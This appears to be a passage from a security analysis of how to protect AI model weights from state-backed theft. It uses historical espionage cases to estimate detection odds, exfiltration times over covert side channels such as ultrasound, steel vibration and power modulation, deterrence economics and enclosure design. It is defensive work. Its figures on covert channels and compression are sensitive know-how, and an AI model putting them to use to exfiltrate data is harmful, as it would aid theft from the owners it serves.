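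Changing keys protects only the messages sent afterwards, and an owner can misjudge whether earlier ones were exposed. When the Pueblo was captured, it still carried keys for November and December 1967 that the crew should have destroyed. NSA presumed they had been destroyed and did not review the older messages for exposure. It learned otherwise when the crew came home almost a year later.

NSA also judged that the captured cipher machines posed little threat by themselves, because an adversary would need the keys too to read American messages. It thought an adversary could get the keys but was unlikely to. According to Mobley, a spy ring led by the sailor John Walker had been giving American keys to the Soviet Union since 1967. A developer who loses encrypted weights should allow for the possibility that someone has stolen the key or will steal it later.

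### Finding the intruder before he reaches the weights

Discovering an implant early can prevent the whole loss. An implant that arrives in a new rack can't copy a model until the owner loads one, and the Syrian case shows that an implant may take months to make contact. The owner can therefore run new racks on unimportant work first. With a 5% weekly chance of discovery, the owner would find 46% of implants during a 12-week quarantine, before any valuable weights arrived. Until the quarantine ended, the owner couldn't run its best model on these expensive accelerators, but could still use them for other work.

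In 1984, NSA took steps to protect replacement equipment for the Moscow embassy before it was delivered. Staff X-rayed every item and took it apart to record what it should look like. They coated components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviets couldn't reproduce. The staples in the burlap around the crates had microscopic markings. Sensors recorded when the trailer doors opened, and couriers travelled with the cargo.

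As far as NSA knows, the Soviets did not interfere with this equipment. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because NSA could have said the same of the typewriters in 1980. The reference records may be the most useful part for an accelerator buyer, because inspectors could compare a suspect component with its earlier X-ray.

Searching a site with 100,000 accelerators as thoroughly as the GUNMAN equipment was searched would take about 200 times as much work. The GUNMAN equipment weighed eleven tons, roughly as much as seven of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks at about 1.5 tons each, and the site would have nearly 1,400 such racks.

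### Catching a copy in progress

Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, and an implant sends them out over a hidden link at 1 megabit per second. The copy takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds,

or about 93 days. If the owner has a 5% chance of discovering the implant each week, the chance of discovering it before the copy is complete is

1 − 0.95^(weeks needed).

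If the copy takes 93 days, or 13.2 weeks, the owner finds about half of such operations before it finishes. At 100 megabits per second the copy takes 22 hours, and the owner's chance of finding the operation in that time is less than 1%.

A hidden link's maximum speed depends on the physics of the route it uses. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI and where Cankaya works. The table applies the same 5% weekly chance to some of the speeds listed in the paper and to the two hypothetical links.

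| Hidden link | Speed | Time for a trillion one-byte weights | Discovered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying a processor's power use through software | 1 kbit/s | 254 years | Nearly 100% |
| Radio signals from ordinary memory, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 99.9% |
| Ultrasound through 6 m of air | 180 kbit/s | 17 months | 98% |
| Hypothetical slow link | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 49% |
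| Vibrations through 6 cm of steel | 17.4 Mbit/s | 5 days | 4% |
| Hypothetical fast link | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.7% |

The physical links were tested over short distances, so a spy would also need a receiver nearby, which gives the owner another object to find. But a thin optical fibre hidden in a legitimate cable could be much faster than anything in the table.

A thief can shorten the copying time by compressing the weights, since models often run acceptably at four bits per weight instead of eight. If the implant or the serving software could do this, the slow copy would take 46 days and the chance of discovery would fall to 29%.

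Using more implants helps the thief less. Eight implants in different racks, each sending an eighth of the model, would finish in under 12 days. But the owner would have eight altered racks to find instead of one, which cancels out the shorter time, so the chance of finding at least one is still about half. The thief also has to get eight implants installed unnoticed.

All these figures hold only if inspections can detect the implant. If they can't detect half of all implants but have a 10% chance each week of finding any of the others, the average weekly chance of detection is still 5%, but the chance of stopping the slow copy falls from 49% to 38%.

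If the owner discovered the theft on day 60, about 65% of the weights would already have left. A model with a third of its layers missing doesn't work, so cutting the link then would still be very worthwhile. But a state with plenty of computing power could train replacements for the missing layers, which may take much less compute than training the whole model. The owner therefore shouldn't leave the link running to learn more about the thief, as a counter-intelligence service might want.

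Slowing the link can be more useful than inspecting more often. MIRI proposes holding every hidden route to a few kilobits per second with metal enclosures, filters, radio jamming and sensors. The underlying limit is the Shannon–Hartley theorem,

maximum speed = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power).

A radio band 1 GHz wide is limited to 1 kilobit per second only if the signal is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. At 5 kilobits per second, transmitting a trillion one-byte weights would take 51 years, so even infrequent inspections could detect the operation before it finished.

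MIRI estimates that the components would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has reported building the whole system. The limit doesn't apply to a technician who carries a drive out.

### Can punishment replace prevention?

Once the copy is complete, discovery can protect the weights only if the fear of it stopped the thief from trying. Suppose a theft is worth *V* to a state and costs *k* to carry out, and the state expects a penalty *C* with probability *p*. It gains nothing on average, and is deterred, when

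*pC* > *V* − *k*.

Suppose *V* is $5 billion and *k* is $1 billion, the top of the budget range in the draft SL5 standard. If the state is certain to be punished, a penalty worth slightly more than $4 billion is enough. But *p* is usually much smaller than the chance of discovery. If the owner has a 50% chance of discovering the theft, a 50% chance of showing who did it, and a 40% chance that its government then acts, *p* is only 10%, and the penalty would have to exceed $40 billion.

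Denial reduces *V*, the value the thief expects before he starts. If an enclosure cuts his chance of success to a tenth, *V* falls to $500 million. The operation then costs more than it is worth, even if nobody punishes him. Denial also doesn't require the owner to prove anything or a government to act.

These values are illustrative, because nobody outside the attacking government knows what the weights are worth to it. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for deterrence than for physical resistance, because an owner can test how hard an enclosure is to open but not how much a foreign leader fears sanctions.

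Past penalties were small. After GUNMAN, the consequences Maneki describes fell on the American side, including $35 million from Congress to improve embassy security. The Dutch expelled the four Russians, and the United States later indicted them. Expulsion and indictment are unpleasant for the officers but cost their government far less than $40 billion.

In the Pueblo case, the United States knew who was responsible and still did not retaliate. It was fighting in Vietnam and wanted the crew back alive. A State Department task force concluded that the available military strikes would do little damage and would probably make it harder to free the men. To secure their release, the United States signed an apology that it publicly repudiated. Fifteen months after the seizure, North Korea shot down an American surveillance aircraft with 31 people aboard, and the United States again did not retaliate.

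### Deniability and wartime

After a covert theft, the owner may be unable to show that an attack took place. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Bloomberg stood by its story. A government that wants to punish the theft of weights would need much clearer evidence than this to persuade its allies.

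Cankaya wants rival states to agree on a procedure before anything goes wrong. It would start by testing the equipment to learn what its ordinary faults look like. After an anomaly, the operator would have to disclose more at each step until the investigation settled whether the cause was error or malice. Cankaya warns against treating every fault as a violation and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as an example of escalating on ambiguous evidence. But a thief's government has not agreed to such a procedure and can refuse to answer questions.

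War weakens deterrence further. A state that already faces sanctions or bombing has less to lose from another accusation, while a leading AI model may be worth more to it. It may also seize the building openly. An inspection that finds intruders after 20 weeks is then useless to the owner, and keeping the weights from the attacker depends on automatic erasure.

The two American crews show why erasure should not depend on people smashing equipment by hand. Both had more than enough time to erase a key electronically. The EP-3 crew cleared the memory of the plane's encrypted voice and data devices but failed to destroy the devices. A data center can also run drills, which should include testing the erasure on working accelerators.

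### What late discovery is still good for

Discovering an implant after it has copied one model is too late to protect that model, but it can prevent later thefts. Suppose a developer loads a new model every 26 weeks, and a fast implant copies each one as soon as it arrives. If nobody discovers it, the implant copies four models in two years. With a 5% weekly chance of discovery, it copies about 1.4 on average, because it has only a 26% chance of remaining undiscovered until the second model arrives.

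An owner who detects part of an implant has to remove all of it. Schneier's *IRONCHEF* reproduces a leaked NSA catalogue entry for a system that pairs malicious software with a hardware implant in a server. If the victim removes the software, the hardware lets the NSA find out why and reinstall it. After finding suspicious software on an AI server, the owner should replace the server and keep the old one for examination.

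Late discovery can also defeat sabotage, which often depends on the victim not knowing about it. IAPS lists both sabotage and theft as aims of states that attack AI data centers. A passage attributed to the CIA in the US intelligence documents describes a growing concern that altered hardware could make weapons fail in a crisis or secretly corrupt data. An owner who finds such hardware a year after delivery but before the crisis can replace it and lose very little.

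An owner who knows that a rival has the weights can retire the model early or keep it away from sensitive work. These steps help because the rival can study the weights for weaknesses to exploit in the copy that the owner still runs. Governments can also stop assuming that the rival is a year behind.

Working out what was exposed requires good records, which the Americans lacked in all three cases. The State Department destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI couldn't establish who had used the bugged typewriters or where the machines had been. The EP-3 had no full inventory of its secret material, so investigators had to rely on the crew's memories. The Pueblo carried keys that NSA thought no longer existed. A developer should record which model ran on which accelerator and keep the record for at least ten years, since the first typewriter bug was in place for nearly eight.

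Sharing discoveries helps other targets. NSA started looking for bugs in Moscow because an ally had reported being bugged. The 2009 US intelligence report said that victims were unwilling to report incidents. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses.

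Inspections also force attackers to use harder methods. The 2009 report predicted that adversaries would turn to supply-chain operations, which it considered difficult and expensive, to get around better security on classified networks. The typewriter bugs had to use low power and short bursts to avoid American detectors. They also missed some characters, including spaces and hyphens. The Soviets still considered the bugs worth building, so the inspections had made the operation harder without preventing it.

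The same losses can look worse over a longer period. NSA's damage assessment called the threat from the Pueblo's lost cipher machines minimal. DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, an article from the US military's media service, quotes a harsher judgement that the probable loss of the machines' logic was an intelligence coup "without parallel in modern history". The first judgement concerned whether an enemy could read American messages, and the second concerned what it could learn about building better ciphers. A rival could likewise learn from stolen weights how their owner designs its models, even after the stolen model is out of date.

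### Should an enclosure be the main defence?

Designers of tamper-responsive enclosures, such as Petrie and Aarne with flexHEG, want the hardware to protect its secrets even when its owner is the attacker. An enclosure that works responds within a fraction of a second, whoever the attacker is, in wartime or peacetime. It erases the key without relying on a guard, who could be bribed. These properties address the weaknesses of deterrence, but only if the enclosure senses an attack that a state may have practised for years on identical hardware.

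Cankaya's verification design uses several layers against tampering, so it does not depend on seals, physical unclonable functions or signing keys alone. Monitors would continuously watch who enters the data center, which devices they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious signals, and inspectors would check random samples of the equipment. Cankaya accepts that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica, but argues that the attacker would still have to get past every layer at once.

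That reasoning applies to a treaty cheat, who has to stay hidden, but a thief only has to succeed once. A cheat who secretly runs AI workloads for a year against a 5% weekly chance of discovery has a 93% chance of being caught. A thief with the fast link faces the same weekly risk for less than a day. MIRI's confidence that detection can work therefore doesn't apply to weight theft, except where its methods also slow the theft.

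The case for several layers is still strong, partly because people misuse good seals. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship that stored cipher keys in tamper-protected canisters inside plastic bags. The man in charge had removed the protection by taking out all the keys at once, and he told her the bags were great for storing fish bait. NSA had supplied the technology without teaching anyone how to use it.

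For weights, the enclosure and its erasure circuit should come first, because a fast copy or an armed seizure leaves no time for anything else. Inspections should focus on what the enclosure cannot detect, mainly parts altered before it was closed and implants added during repairs. Such an implant may send data out slowly to stay hidden, so inspectors also have their best chance in these cases of finding it before all the weights are gone.
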